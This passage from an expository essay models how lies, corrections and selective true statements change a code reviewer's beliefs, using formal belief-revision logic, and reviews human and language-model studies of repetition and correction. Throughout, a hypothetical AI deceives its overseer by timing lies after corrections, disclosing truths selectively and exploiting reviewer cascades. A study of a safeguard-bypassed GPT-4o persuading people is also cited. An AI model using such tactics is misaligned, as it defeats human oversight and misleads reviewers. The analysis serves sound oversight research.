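The guarantee for radical upgrades depends on someone stating the negation of each lie. Suppose the AI says ¬f once, and from then on the reviewer hears only l, repeatedly. Her belief in ¬f is then entrenched, as shown earlier. The proportion of lies in what she has heard shrinks towards zero, but that doesn't help her, because she doesn't count how often she hears each claim. A stream that is complete for the actual world would have to include f.

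Other true statements can remove the false belief without directly contradicting the lie, but they don't always remove the lie's effect on her ranking. The table compares three ways of correcting a radical reviewer after the lie ¬f.

| What she hears after the lie | Ranking | Verdict if she then accepts ¬l |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a fault", then "someone altered the log" | (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) | fault |
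| "There is a fault and someone altered the log" | (f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) | no fault |
| "Someone altered the log", then "if someone altered the log, there is a fault" | (f, l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) | no fault |

All three corrections leave her with only true beliefs about the facts, but only the first erases the lie. The second gives her just as much information, but a radical upgrade with a conjunction moves only the world where both halves are true to the top, and the other three stay in the order the lie gave them. The AI could then revive its claim about the fault by lying about the log, just as it could with the conservative reviewer. A colleague who wants to undo a lie told to a radical reviewer should therefore deny it in one sentence and put anything else he knows in another.

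### Lies that never stop

If the AI never stops lying, the stream is not self-correcting, no matter how diligent the colleague is, and the radical reviewer's beliefs never settle. She believes ¬f from each lie until the next correction, so the share of time she is wrong depends on the gaps between lies and corrections.

Suppose a cycle of 100 reports repeats forever, with one false report of ¬f from the AI, one report of f from the colleague, and 98 true reports of l. If the colleague speaks directly after the AI, the overseer is wrong about the fault after one report in every 100. If he speaks just before the AI's next lie, she is wrong after 99 in every 100. In both cases, 1% of the reports are lies. So an AI that wants to mislead her doesn't need to lie often, provided it can speak soon after each correction and then keep the subject from coming up.

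(A conservative reviewer who starts with the usual ranking is wrong about the fault after one report in 100 in either case, because the first mention of tampering brings her back to f.)

An overseer could avoid the dependence on timing by counting reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem where counting works but waiting for a refutation fails. Either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Any finite number of black swans is consistent with the first hypothesis, so someone who believes it and waits for a contradiction will never see one. One rule that works is to keep the current hypothesis until more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour. The exceptions eventually run out, and the true colour's share then rises past any threshold below 100%.

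Suppose the reviewer applies this rule to reports about the fault. If 80% of them are true in the long run, her verdict settles on f, even though the lies never stop and nobody makes sure each one is corrected. But if the AI speaks first and then takes turns with the colleague, she adopts ¬f after the first report and never changes back, because f's share of the reports never rises above 50%. The radical reviewer would have been right half the time. Counting reports makes the reviewer less vulnerable to the most recent lie but more vulnerable to repetition, and the AI can repeat a lie as often as it likes.

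### Several reviewers with different reports

Oversight often falls to a team whose members don't all hear the same things. Gierasimczuk and Skafte ask whether a group's belief converges to the actual world when its members start with the same ranking and revise it in the same way, but each from her own stream of reports. All the reports are true, and any stream may be incomplete as long as every true observation reaches at least one member. After each round of reports, a merging rule combines the individual rankings into a joint one.

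Under deletion, the group provably succeeds whenever a lone agent would. The group keeps only the worlds that every agent still considers possible. Deletion doesn't depend on the order of the reports or how often each occurs, so intersecting the agents' remaining worlds gives the same result as giving all the reports to one agent. The proof covers only true reports. When a report is false, intersection makes the group more fragile than its members. If the AI falsely tells one reviewer that there is no fault, she deletes the actual world, and the intersection then excludes it for everyone.

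Radical upgrades do depend on order, which makes rankings harder to merge. One obvious rule keeps only the comparisons on which all agents agree. It leaves the group without a verdict as soon as one agent has learned something that reverses a comparison and another has not. Majority rule is worse. Suppose three reviewers have all accepted the lie ¬f, and a colleague shows the fault to one of them. For every pair of worlds, the other two still agree with each other, so the joint ranking is theirs:

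(¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l)

The team believes that there is no fault, and keeps believing this until someone tells a second reviewer. Gierasimczuk and Skafte attribute this to the rule giving agents who have learned nothing as much say as the one who has learned something.

They therefore propose a *descendant merge*, which remembers the ranking that the agents started with. It collects every comparison that at least one agent has reversed since then. For worlds that the starting ranking did not compare, it adopts an order if some agent holds it and no agent holds the opposite. In the case of the three reviewers, let the shared starting point be their ranking after the lie. The informed reviewer has since moved both f-worlds above both ¬f-worlds. The merge adopts those four changes, and the team believes in the fault. (It drops the comparisons that nobody has reversed, so the team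 has no view about the log.)

Gierasimczuk and Skafte conjecture, but have not proved, that a group of radical revisers using this merge can learn from true reports whatever a single one can, if the group starts from a particular ranking. That ranking puts s at least as high as t exactly when every observation true at s is also true at t. They also conjecture that under these conditions the merge always produces a transitive ranking. In the reviewer's problem, this starting ranking compares no two different worlds. If one reviewer then hears only f and another only l, the merge puts (f, l) alone on top, as the conjecture predicts.

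The merge can go wrong when reports can be false. Gierasimczuk and Skafte call a set of streams collectively correcting if each error is later followed by its negation in at least one stream, which need not be the one where the error occurred. Suppose two reviewers consider only whether there is a fault, and both initially believe that there is. The AI tells the first that there is none. A colleague, who doesn't know whom the AI has spoken to, then tells the second that there is one. The first reviewer has reversed her ranking, but the second has not, because the correction only told her what she already believed. Since the merge is based on reversals and the only reversal is the first reviewer's, the result is the AI's lie that there is no fault.

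With all four worlds and the usual starting ranking, the first reviewer ends with (¬f, ¬l) on top and the second with (f, ¬l), so both believe that the log is intact. When we collect the comparisons that either has reversed, the only world with nothing above it is (¬f, l). The team would conclude that the code is sound and that someone altered the log, which neither member believes and nobody has told them. The merged relation isn't transitive, since it puts (¬f, l) above (f, l) and (f, l) above (¬f, ¬l) but doesn't compare (¬f, l) with (¬f, ¬l). This does not refute the conjectures, which assume true reports and a different starting point.

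The priority merge repairs the two-world example if the second reviewer takes precedence. Gierasimczuk and Skafte show that such an order could come from cutting one self-correcting sequence into consecutive pieces and giving one to each reviewer. Any error is then corrected later in the same piece or in a later one, so reviewers with later pieces should take precedence. In a real team, the reports don't arrive in consecutive pieces, and the AI may speak to whomever it likes, so the reviewers would do better to pool dated reports instead of rankings. A single radical reviser who works through the pooled reports in date order needs no merging rule. The error-correction lemma then applies regardless of who heard the lie and who heard the correction, as long as the correction has the later date.

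## True statements that mislead

An AI that never says anything false can still deceive the reviewer, because her belief in the fault is true but not safe. Suppose that, before she has heard any other report, it truthfully tells her "someone altered the log or there is no fault". This statement is false only in the world she considers most plausible. Whether she deletes worlds or uses either soft upgrade, (¬f, ¬l) becomes her most plausible world, and she wrongly believes there is no fault.

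The statement is logically equivalent to "if the log is intact, there is no fault", which is all that a hedging reviewer takes from the lie ¬f. A radical upgrade gives the same ranking in both cases. This helped the hedging reviewer, who would otherwise have accepted the lie outright, but it harms the radical reviewer, who would have gone on believing in the fault if the AI had kept quiet. The damage is no harder to repair than it was after the hedge, since either news of the tampering or a look at the fault itself would give the radical reviewer the whole truth.

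The AI has not lied by van Ditmarsch's definition, since it believes what it says. It also passes Rodenhäuser's test for honesty, because the reviewer ends up with a strong belief in the statement and the AI has one too. But it doesn't tell her that it believes the "or" statement only because it believes someone altered the log. If it had said only that someone altered the log, she would have been right about everything.

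### What an AI can do with truths alone

Of the seven non-trivial truths about the fault and the log, two would immediately lead the reviewer to believe the whole truth: "someone altered the log" and "there is a fault and someone altered the log". Three would leave her beliefs unchanged. The remaining two, the statement above and "there is a fault if and only if someone altered the log", would make her believe that there is no fault (¬f).

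An AI that knows the overseer's ranking can make her believe in any world she ranks above the actual one, by telling her truthfully that one of the two is actual. True statements about plain facts never move a lower-ranked world above the actual one, so the AI can't make her believe in (¬f, l), as a liar could. The higher she initially ranks the actual world, the fewer false worlds a truthful AI can make her believe in.

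Van Benthem and Smets describe someone misled by a true statement as having a correct belief for the wrong reason, since her belief in the fault is based on a world that is not the actual one.

A simple true statement can also mislead. In *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*, Smets gives the example of Professor Winestein, who feels like a genius and knows that he is a genius, drunk or both. He believes that he is a sober genius. He considers it less plausible that he is drunk and not a genius, and least plausible that he is both drunk and a genius, though in fact he is both. A friend truthfully tells him that he is drunk. He believes her and stops believing that he is a genius. If she then truthfully adds that he is a genius, a radical upgrade gives him the whole truth, but a conservative one returns him to the belief that he is sober.

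The reviewer's colleague, who ranks (¬f, l) above (f, l), is in Winestein's position. The true statement "someone altered the log", which would lead the reviewer to the whole truth, makes the colleague believe that the code is sound. To mislead with true statements, an AI therefore has to know how its listener ranks the possibilities.

Selective disclosure repeats this tactic over time. In the terms of learning theory, the AI's stream of reports is sound but incomplete, meaning that every report is true but some truths are never reported. The AI can repeat "someone altered the log or there is no fault" for years. It can also volunteer "there is a fault if and only if someone altered the log" and "if someone altered the log, there is a fault." All three statements are true in (¬f, ¬l) as well as in the actual world, so they never give the reviewer a reason to give up her false belief. To hide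 only the tampering, the AI can report the fault as often as she likes and never mention the log. The guarantees for sound and complete streams don't cover either case.

### Truths about the listener's own beliefs

A statement about the listener's beliefs can tell her something new about the world, even if she already knows what she believes, as Smets points out in *Learning by Questions and Answers*, a set of lecture slides. Suppose the reviewer believes that nobody altered the log. If someone truthfully tells her "you are wrong about the log", she concludes that someone did alter it. Because she has now corrected her belief, the statement would be false if repeated.

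Here the same truth can't be heard repeatedly, and hearing a plain fact again has no effect. Baltag and Smets use Charles the pollster again to show that some truths can be heard repeatedly and still have an effect. D, N and R are the worlds where Mary votes Democrat, doesn't vote and votes Republican. Charles's ranking is D ≺ N ≺ R, and R is the actual world.

An informant tells Charles, "Either Mary will vote Republican, or you are wrong about whether she will vote Democrat." The statement is true because Mary will vote Republican. Charles upgrades conservatively.

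| His ranking when he hears it | Worlds where the statement is true | His ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| D ≺ N ≺ R | N and R | N ≺ D ≺ R |
| N ≺ D ≺ R | D and R | D ≺ N ≺ R |

At first he believes that she will vote Democrat, so he is wrong in the worlds where she doesn't. The best world where the statement is true is N, where she doesn't vote, so he comes to believe that she won't vote. Now he is wrong about the Democrats only in D, where she votes Democrat, so when he hears the statement again, D is the best world where it is true. He believes again that she will vote Democrat, and the cycle can repeat forever. The statement is true every time, yet he alternates between two false beliefs. R never rises because a conservative upgrade promotes only the best world where the statement is true, and that world is always one ranked above R.

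Repeated radical upgrades with the same statement work well. The first gives N ≺ R ≺ D, the second gives R ≺ D ≺ N, and further repeats change nothing. To unsettle a radical listener, the informant needs a statement about Charles's *conditional* beliefs: "If you truthfully learned that Mary won't vote Republican, you would be wrong about whether she will vote Democrat." This is true in R because nobody there could truthfully learn that Mary won't vote Republican.

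| Telling | Worlds where the statement is true | Ranking afterwards | He believes | If not Republican, he believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | D ≺ N ≺ R | Democrat | Democrat |
| 1 | N and R | N ≺ R ≺ D | no vote | no vote |
| 2 | D and R | R ≺ D ≺ N | Republican | Democrat |
| 3 | N and R | R ≺ N ≺ D | Republican | no vote |
| 4 | D and R | R ≺ D ≺ N | Republican | Democrat |

From the second telling on, he correctly believes that Mary will vote Republican. But the two worlds below R swap places with each telling, so his belief about what she will do if she doesn't vote Republican keeps changing. If someone later lies to him that she won't vote Republican, what he then believes depends on whether he has heard the original statement an odd or an even number of times.

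The AI can play the first trick on the reviewer by repeatedly telling her, "Either there is a fault and someone altered the log, or you are wrong about the fault." If she revises conservatively, her belief alternates between (¬f, ¬l) and (f, ¬l). She trusts the log throughout, and she is left believing that the code is sound if the AI stops after an odd number of tellings. If she revises radically, the first telling misleads her in the same way, but after the second she believes (f, l), that there is a fault and the log was altered.

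### The Belief Convergence Theorem

The contrast between the two kinds of listener holds in general. An upgrade is *truthful* if the statement is true in the actual world when the listener hears it. Baltag and Smets first proved the Belief Convergence Theorem in *Learning by questions and answers* (2009). It states that on a finite model, every endless stream of truthful radical upgrades eventually stops changing the listener's set of most plausible worlds, so her simple beliefs about the facts stay the same from then on. This holds even if the statements differ from one another or are about her own beliefs.

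To see why, let U be the set of worlds that she finds at least as plausible as the actual one. U always contains the actual world and the worlds at the top of her ranking. When she makes a truthful radical upgrade with φ, the actual world is among the φ-worlds that move up, so any world in U where φ is false falls below it and leaves U. No world can enter U, because a φ-world that was below the actual one stays below it. U can therefore only shrink, and in a finite model it must eventually stop shrinking. From then on, every statement she hears is true throughout U. An upgrade never reorders worlds where the statement has the same truth value, so the top of her ranking no longer changes.

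The argument also limits how often truths can change her mind, because each change at the top removes at least one world from U. The reviewer starts with two worlds above the actual one, so truthful radical upgrades can change her beliefs about the facts at most twice, however long the stream is. Charles also starts with two, and the table above shows both changes.

If a plain condition is true in the actual world, her beliefs given that condition also settle, because the best worlds where it holds are in U. Only beliefs given a false condition can keep changing forever, like Charles's beliefs about how Mary votes if she doesn't vote Republican.

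If the informant keeps repeating one statement that mentions only simple beliefs and knowledge, the whole ranking eventually stops changing. Once Charles's simple beliefs stop changing, the statement is true in the same worlds every time, so repeating it has the same effect as repeating a plain fact. Repeating a statement about conditional beliefs is not guaranteed to settle the ranking, although Smets notes that some such statements do, including the teacher's announcement in the surprise examination puzzle.

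One step of the argument fails for conservative upgrades. They never bring a world into U either, but they can reorder the worlds inside it without removing any. Smets explains this by treating an upgrade as a ranked list of answers to a question and calling it *correct* if the top answer is true. The theorem holds for correct upgrades of every kind. A radical upgrade with φ answers the question whether φ, so it is correct whenever φ is true. A conservative upgrade with φ answers the question whether the actual world is one of the best φ-worlds. Charles's informant tells him something true, but the answer Charles takes in when he first hears it is that Mary won't vote, which is false.

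### When beliefs settle on the truth

Settled beliefs may still be false, like those of a reviewer who hears only that either someone altered the log or there is no fault. Baltag and Smets give conditions under which beliefs end up true. They call a stream *complete* if its statements are all true only in worlds that agree with the actual one on everything the language can express. A complete stream need not contain every truth. For the reviewer, "there is a fault" and "if there is a fault, someone altered the log" are enough.

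The table gives their results for a listener who starts with a finite model and either deletes worlds or uses radical upgrades. Every statement must be true when she hears it.

| Further condition on the stream | Where her beliefs end up |
|---|---|
| none | settled, but possibly false |
| complete | she believes a statement if and only if it is true |
| each statement is one she doesn't yet believe, and the stream stops only when no such truth is left | the same |
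| each statement is one she believes to be false, and the stream stops only when no such truth is left | all her beliefs are true, but she may lack an opinion on some matters |

The second row follows from the argument about U. A world that is still most plausible once her beliefs have settled was in U all along, so every statement in the stream was true there. If the stream is complete, that world agrees with the actual one about everything she can express. Conservative upgrades can fail even when the stream is complete. Charles's first stream is complete, since R is the only world where two successive tellings are both true, but his beliefs never settle.

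Baltag and Smets call a stream of the kind in the last row *belief-correcting*. Under deletion or radical upgrades it must be finite, because each correction removes a world from U. When it stops, the listener has no false beliefs, because the negation of any false belief would be a truth that she believes to be false, and the stream should have continued. The proof is sound, but it depends mainly on the requirement that someone carry on until nothing is left to correct, which a selective AI will not do.

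A correction does not always leave the reviewer better informed. "Someone altered the log or there is no fault" is a belief-correcting statement for her, because before she heard it she believed its negation, that there is a fault and the log is intact. When she dropped that false belief she also lost a true one, and she went from one wrong answer about the fault and the log to two. Baltag and Smets propose measuring distance from the truth by the longest sequence of truths she could still learn from, each new to her when it arrives. By that measure she has made progress, because the longest such sequence contained two truths before and now contains only one. But the measure describes how much correction she may still need, which is little help if she has to decide today whether to approve the code.

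A listener who deletes worlds eventually knows the truth, while one who makes radical upgrades, like the bold ornithologist, comes to believe it but cannot tell that she has reached it. Baltag and Smets add that the analogous claims for infinite models are false.

### Truths announced to a group

When several people hear a statement together, each revises her own ranking. If it is common knowledge that they all treat the statement the same way, logicians call this a *joint upgrade*. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the reviewer and her colleague know each other's rankings. They are told, truthfully, that someone altered the log, and both make a radical upgrade, which leaves them disagreeing about the fault. Van Benthem and Smets note that a joint radical upgrade changes nothing once it is common knowledge that everyone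 strongly believes the statement, so repeating it won't resolve the disagreement.

In *Group belief dynamics under iterated revision* (2009), Baltag and Smets ask what happens in the muddy children puzzle if the announcements are true but the children merely believe them. In the smallest version, two children both have mud on their faces. Each sees only the other's face and assumes that his own is clean. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy. The second child then says truthfully, "I don't believe that I am muddy." If the first child were clean, the second would have seen a clean face, trusted their father and concluded that he himself was muddy. So the first child comes to believe, correctly, that he is muddy. In the usual version he would know it, but here he still considers it possible that somebody was mistaken.

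Thinking about what others believe helps this group. The convergence theorem also applies to it, since Van Benthem and Smets state the theorem for any number of listeners. Under a stream of truthful joint radical upgrades, every member's simple beliefs eventually stop changing. As with one listener, those final beliefs may be false.

### Honest guesses and informational cascades

A group can reach a false conclusion even when nobody chooses which truths it hears. *Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) analyses a standard example with two urns. Urn W contains two white balls and one black, and urn B contains one white and two black. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which urn to put in a room. People enter one at a time, draw a ball, look at it, put it back, and tell everyone which urn they think it is, without revealing the ball's colour. If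 the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own ball.

Suppose the urn is B and the first two people both draw white. Each guesses W, and the others can work out what they saw. Two white balls make W four times as likely as B. The third person draws a black ball, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, so she still guesses W. She would have guessed the same with a white ball, so the others learn nothing from her guess. The fourth person is therefore in the same position, and so is everyone after that. This is an informational cascade, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines as a situation where someone's best choice doesn't depend on her private information.

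The first two people both draw white with probability 1/9 and both draw black with probability 4/9. Otherwise their guesses cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. A cascade therefore begins eventually, and it is wrong one time in five. That is better than a single person, who is wrong one time in three, but adding more people doesn't improve it. If 101 people guessed in private and then voted, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

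Baltag and colleagues prove that people can't escape the cascade by reasoning, even if they reason perfectly about what everyone else knows and about the procedure itself. After two guesses of W, it is common knowledge that a cascade has begun, but the third person still guesses W because it is still her best estimate and she is rewarded for her own accuracy. The same thing happens if people count pieces of evidence instead of calculating probabilities, since two white balls outnumber one black.

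Every announcement in a cascade truly reports what the speaker thinks, but the group never learns the colours of the later balls. A team of code reviewers who each run one fallible check and post their verdicts in turn would have the same problem. An AI could exploit it without making any statements if it could choose which two reviewers looked first, or what they looked at.

### Do the right questions help?

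A natural reply is that the overseer should ask questions instead of letting the AI choose which truths to tell her. Baltag and Smets model a yes-or-no question as a statement and its negation, and suppose that the listener receives whichever is true. If her questions are complete, meaning that the true answers together single out the actual world, their convergence result applies. The radical reviewer needs only two questions, "is there a fault?" and "did anyone alter the log?", in either order. For n independent facts she needs n questions, so she needs only twenty for twenty facts, even though those facts allow over a million worlds.

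Asking direct questions is a good answer to selective disclosure by an AI that won't lie. If the AI says that either someone altered the log or there is no fault, the overseer can ask whether anyone altered the log. The AI has to say yes, and she learns everything. But the question must have a definite list of answers, and she must insist on one of them. "Is there anything I should know about this code?" lets the AI choose which truths to tell.

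The corresponding repair for cascades is to ask people for their evidence as well as their verdicts. In the urn example, it is enough for each person to reveal the colour of her ball or the probability she assigns to each urn. Baltag and colleagues doubt that this works in general. In other examples, a cascade forms even though people share some of their evidence. Sharing all of it would stop the cascade if everyone were honest and trusted one another, but the facts that might matter are practically unlimited, and people often can't tell which ones do. Baltag and colleagues prefer to have some members of the group ignore the others and rely on their own observations. In the urn example, these members would be wrong more often than those who follow the crowd, but their guesses would give the group new information.

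Questions also leave the overseer dependent on the AI's answers, so if it is willing to lie when asked directly, she again faces the problem of false reports. And questions can repair only the omissions she thinks of. A reviewer who has never considered tampering will not ask about the log, so she may get a true answer to every question she asks and still trust the log.

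## How people and language models respond to repetition and correction

The soft upgrades make two predictions that researchers can test on real overseers. First, telling a plain lie twice in a row should have the same effect as telling it once. Second, if a denial directly follows the lie, the listener should end up believing what she would have believed if she had heard only the denial, as Darwiche and Pearl's postulate C2 requires. For a radical reviewer, the error-correction lemma extends the second prediction to denials that come much later.

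### People who hear a claim again

Since 1977 psychologists have studied the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. In a typical experiment, participants first see statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate a list that mixes these with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they found that participants rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. The effect was about the same for true and false statements.

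That figure compares statements people had seen before with new ones. The prediction is about a second telling compared with a first, so a better test varies the number of tellings. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people obscure but true trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each item was. A week later, the same people rated how true the items were, from 1 to 6.

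| Times shown | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, first experiment (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | | |
| Mean rating, second experiment (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | | | | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

In both experiments, statements shown nine times scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than statements shown once. So repetition does add something, contrary to the prediction, although about half of the total gain came from the first showing. Differences beyond nine showings were too small to be statistically reliable. (The samples are small, and more than 60% of the people who signed up dropped out or failed a check.)

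This curve best matches a listener who counts repeats as evidence but gives each one less weight than the last. It matches only loosely, because a scale that ends at 6 would also flatten equal steps. None of the operators in the earlier sections produces quite this curve. The rule that adds a fixed amount to the ranks gives equal steps, and an improvement operator stops having any effect after a few tellings.

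A radical reviser could even produce part of the curve. After a series of radical upgrades with unrelated statements, she finds the most recent ones hardest to give up. If the order is random, then on average a statement shown once appears halfway through the session, and one shown nine times makes its last appearance nine-tenths of the way through. Hassan and Barber did not record the orders, so they can't separate the effect of repetition from that of recency. But the difference in recency is about twenty minutes, which probably matters little a week later.

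People rating trivia have no reason to suspect that someone is trying to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which readers saw a claim about microcredit up to seven times in an interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that he was trying to persuade them, and they trusted him less. The counting rules leave out this loss of trust. An AI that tells the reviewer ten times that the code is sound might lose more credibility by raising suspicion than it gains through repetition.

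When participants had to judge a statement's truth on first seeing it, repetition raised their later truth ratings by only 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. When they first did something irrelevant with the statement, the effect was 0.42. This difference is the most useful clue to how repetition would affect an expert reviewer. She judges truth from the start, so studies of people reading in passing probably overstate the effect on her. But Ye and colleagues note that the protection from an early judgement seems to wear off after about two days, and that relevant knowledge doesn't prevent the effect. For news headlines, the effect was 0.17, less than half that for ordinary statements. Headline studies can show that repetition alone is enough to raise a rating, but they don't measure how often it would make an expert approve faulty code, because their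 participants don't make approval decisions or have code they can run.

### People who hear a correction

In Ye and colleagues' analysis, general warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Signs that a particular statement was false worked much better. When statements carried such a sign at first exposure, repeated statements scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than new ones.

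Corrections are less successful when the false claim explains something. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard task, in which three groups read a report of a warehouse fire. For two of the groups, the report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and one of these groups later reads that the liquids did not cause the fire. The third group never reads about the liquids. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions. People who read the correction mention the liquids less than those who didn't, but often still more than the group that never heard of them, which is called the *continued influence effect*. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the effect occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction and in people who were warned about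 the effect beforehand.

Neither soft upgrade behaves like this. Suppose a listener with no prior opinion hears that flammable liquids caused the fire (*c*), then that there were explosions (*x*), and then that *c* is false (¬*c*). A radical listener ends up believing *x* and ¬*c*, as she should. A conservative listener drops *c* but also stops believing in the explosions, for the same reason that she forgets the colour of the red bird. Real participants remember both the explosions and the correction, but still use the liquids to explain what happened.

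A counting rule comes closer if the correction carries less weight than the original report. The false belief then weakens without disappearing. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports a similar pattern. Corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation equally, but negative misinformation had a larger initial effect, so some of that effect remained. But group averages can mislead. If corrections halve average reliance on a false claim, everyone may be half convinced, or half may accept the correction fully while the rest reject it.

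*Vaccination against misinformation* reports that people tend to believe misinformation more than its correction, whatever the source of the correction. The models of trust, by contrast, suggest that a more trusted corrector would help. The paper finds inoculation more promising. Inoculation exposes people beforehand to a weakened form of the misleading argument, and it reduced the continued influence effect.

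The remedy with the clearest rationale is a replacement explanation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises research showing that people need a coherent alternative to fill the gap that a retraction leaves. In terms of possible worlds, someone who can't think of another cause has no world in which the explosions happened without the liquids, and no upgrade can supply one. This need for an alternative may also explain why *Did he or didn't he?* finds mixed evidence that retracted claims affect people's impressions of others. When the claims about a person are unrelated facts, retracting one leaves no gap to fill.

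So a colleague who corrects the lie ¬f should also tell the reviewer that the tests seemed to pass because someone altered the log. If she revises radically, he should still explain this in a separate sentence.

Some corrections succeed completely. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed persuaded participants to believe conspiracies. The researchers then revealed the deception, and another instance of the model rebutted each false claim the first had made. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below its starting level. Postulate C2 would lead us to expect this overshoot, since the rebuttal alone would also have lowered belief. Unlike the one-line retraction in the warehouse task, this correction discredited the source and answered its arguments one by one.

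### How close these experiments come to testing the postulates

The warehouse task would test C2 directly if it included a group that heard only the correction. The usual comparison group heard neither statement. But hearing only that the liquids did not cause the fire shouldn't make people blame them more, unless mentioning the liquids gives them the idea. So if people accept the correction and still rely on the liquids more than those who never heard of them, they probably violate C2.

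*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) examined the AGM ideal of giving up as little as possible. Participants received a general rule, a fact, and new information that contradicted what the two implied. For example, they were told that worried people find it hard to concentrate, that someone was worried, and that this person nevertheless concentrated well. They could restore consistency by giving up either the rule or the fact. The researchers counted giving up the rule as non-minimal, because a rule has more consequences.

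In the first experiment, 62 people explained the contradiction in their own words, and 83% of the classifiable explanations changed a rule. In the second, 60 people received an explanation from a supposedly trustworthy source, such as that some worried people have good coping strategies, and 86% of revisions changed more than necessary. The third replaced the general rules with several specific cases. Participants changed an average of 2.1 to 2.9 statements when one change would have been enough, and 3.8 when two would have been enough.

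These results count against a simple form of minimalism, but they provide little evidence against the AGM postulates. As Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge, classical theories of revision for sets of sentences allow a person to give up either the rule or the fact. In a plausibility model, someone who gives up the rule treats worlds where the rule has exceptions as more plausible than worlds where the fact is false. The explanations in the last two experiments were also new evidence against the rules, so changing the rules was a reasonable response. The design could not test the Success postulate because it assumed that participants would accept the new information.

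Camargo would not regard even a clear violation of AGM's postulates as a problem for AGM, because the postulates describe how a rational person revises beliefs, and a person who violates them would count as irrational. AGM can therefore remain a standard of rationality even if people don't meet it, but predicting what a lie will do to a human reviewer requires knowing how people actually revise their beliefs.

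### Language models that meet the same claim again

Language models now do much of the reviewing. In 2023, Lewis Griffin and colleagues found an illusory truth effect in text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer but small models. Each model played a social media user and saw five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in all five. It then rated the repeated statement and three unseen ones from 1 to 7.

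Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.98 points for Google's Gemma-3-4b and 1.01 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.10 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no reliable change. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, so familiarity seems to have raised its ratings in general. The experiment compared five showings with none, so even Gemma's result doesn't show that a second telling adds to the first.

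Larger models also change their answers as text accumulates. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. After reading long political texts, xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When one model tried to persuade another, the persuaded model's stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, but its choice of actions kept changing as the conversation went on. So asking an AI reviewer for its opinion may not reveal how much a long conversation has influenced it.

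Many of these questions have no agreed answer, and each round brought new arguments, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) instead used fabricated evidence to support false claims. One carefully refined piece of evidence strongly raised GPT-5's belief score, and each further piece raised it by less, much as each repetition of a trivia statement did for people.

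Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four open-weight models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed each model the answers of six simulated peers, with no reasons or evidence, and asked again. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed peers | all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed peers | all peers right |
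|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but that may be partly because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder. The differences between models seem more informative. Qwen accepts almost any answer its peers agree on, true or false, as the Success postulate requires. Gemma's answers hardly change in either case, which is close to Rodenhäuser's neutrality. No single operator describes all language models, so an overseer's designer would have to test the particular model.

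### Language models that receive a correction

When a correction is plain and recent, models often follow it. In a test of seven models, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) found that only 1 of 35 outputs followed a rule after the user had revoked it. When the researchers inserted an outdated summary that still contained the rule, 26 of 35 outputs followed it. With an updated summary, none did. A radical reviser would behave similarly, because the old summary in effect states the revoked rule again. An AI reviewer that keeps notes between sessions can read a corrected lie again every time it loads them, so somebody has to correct the notes as well.

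Other experiments find traces of the old information without any such reminder. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that even frontier reasoning models sometimes answer with an outdated value after an update. In open-source models, they could recover the new value from the model's internal activity even when its answer gave the old one. Tests on Qwen and Pythia models showed that the failure came from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text affects the output. Attention favoured the old values. These models resemble the people who remember the correction to the warehouse story but still blame the liquids.

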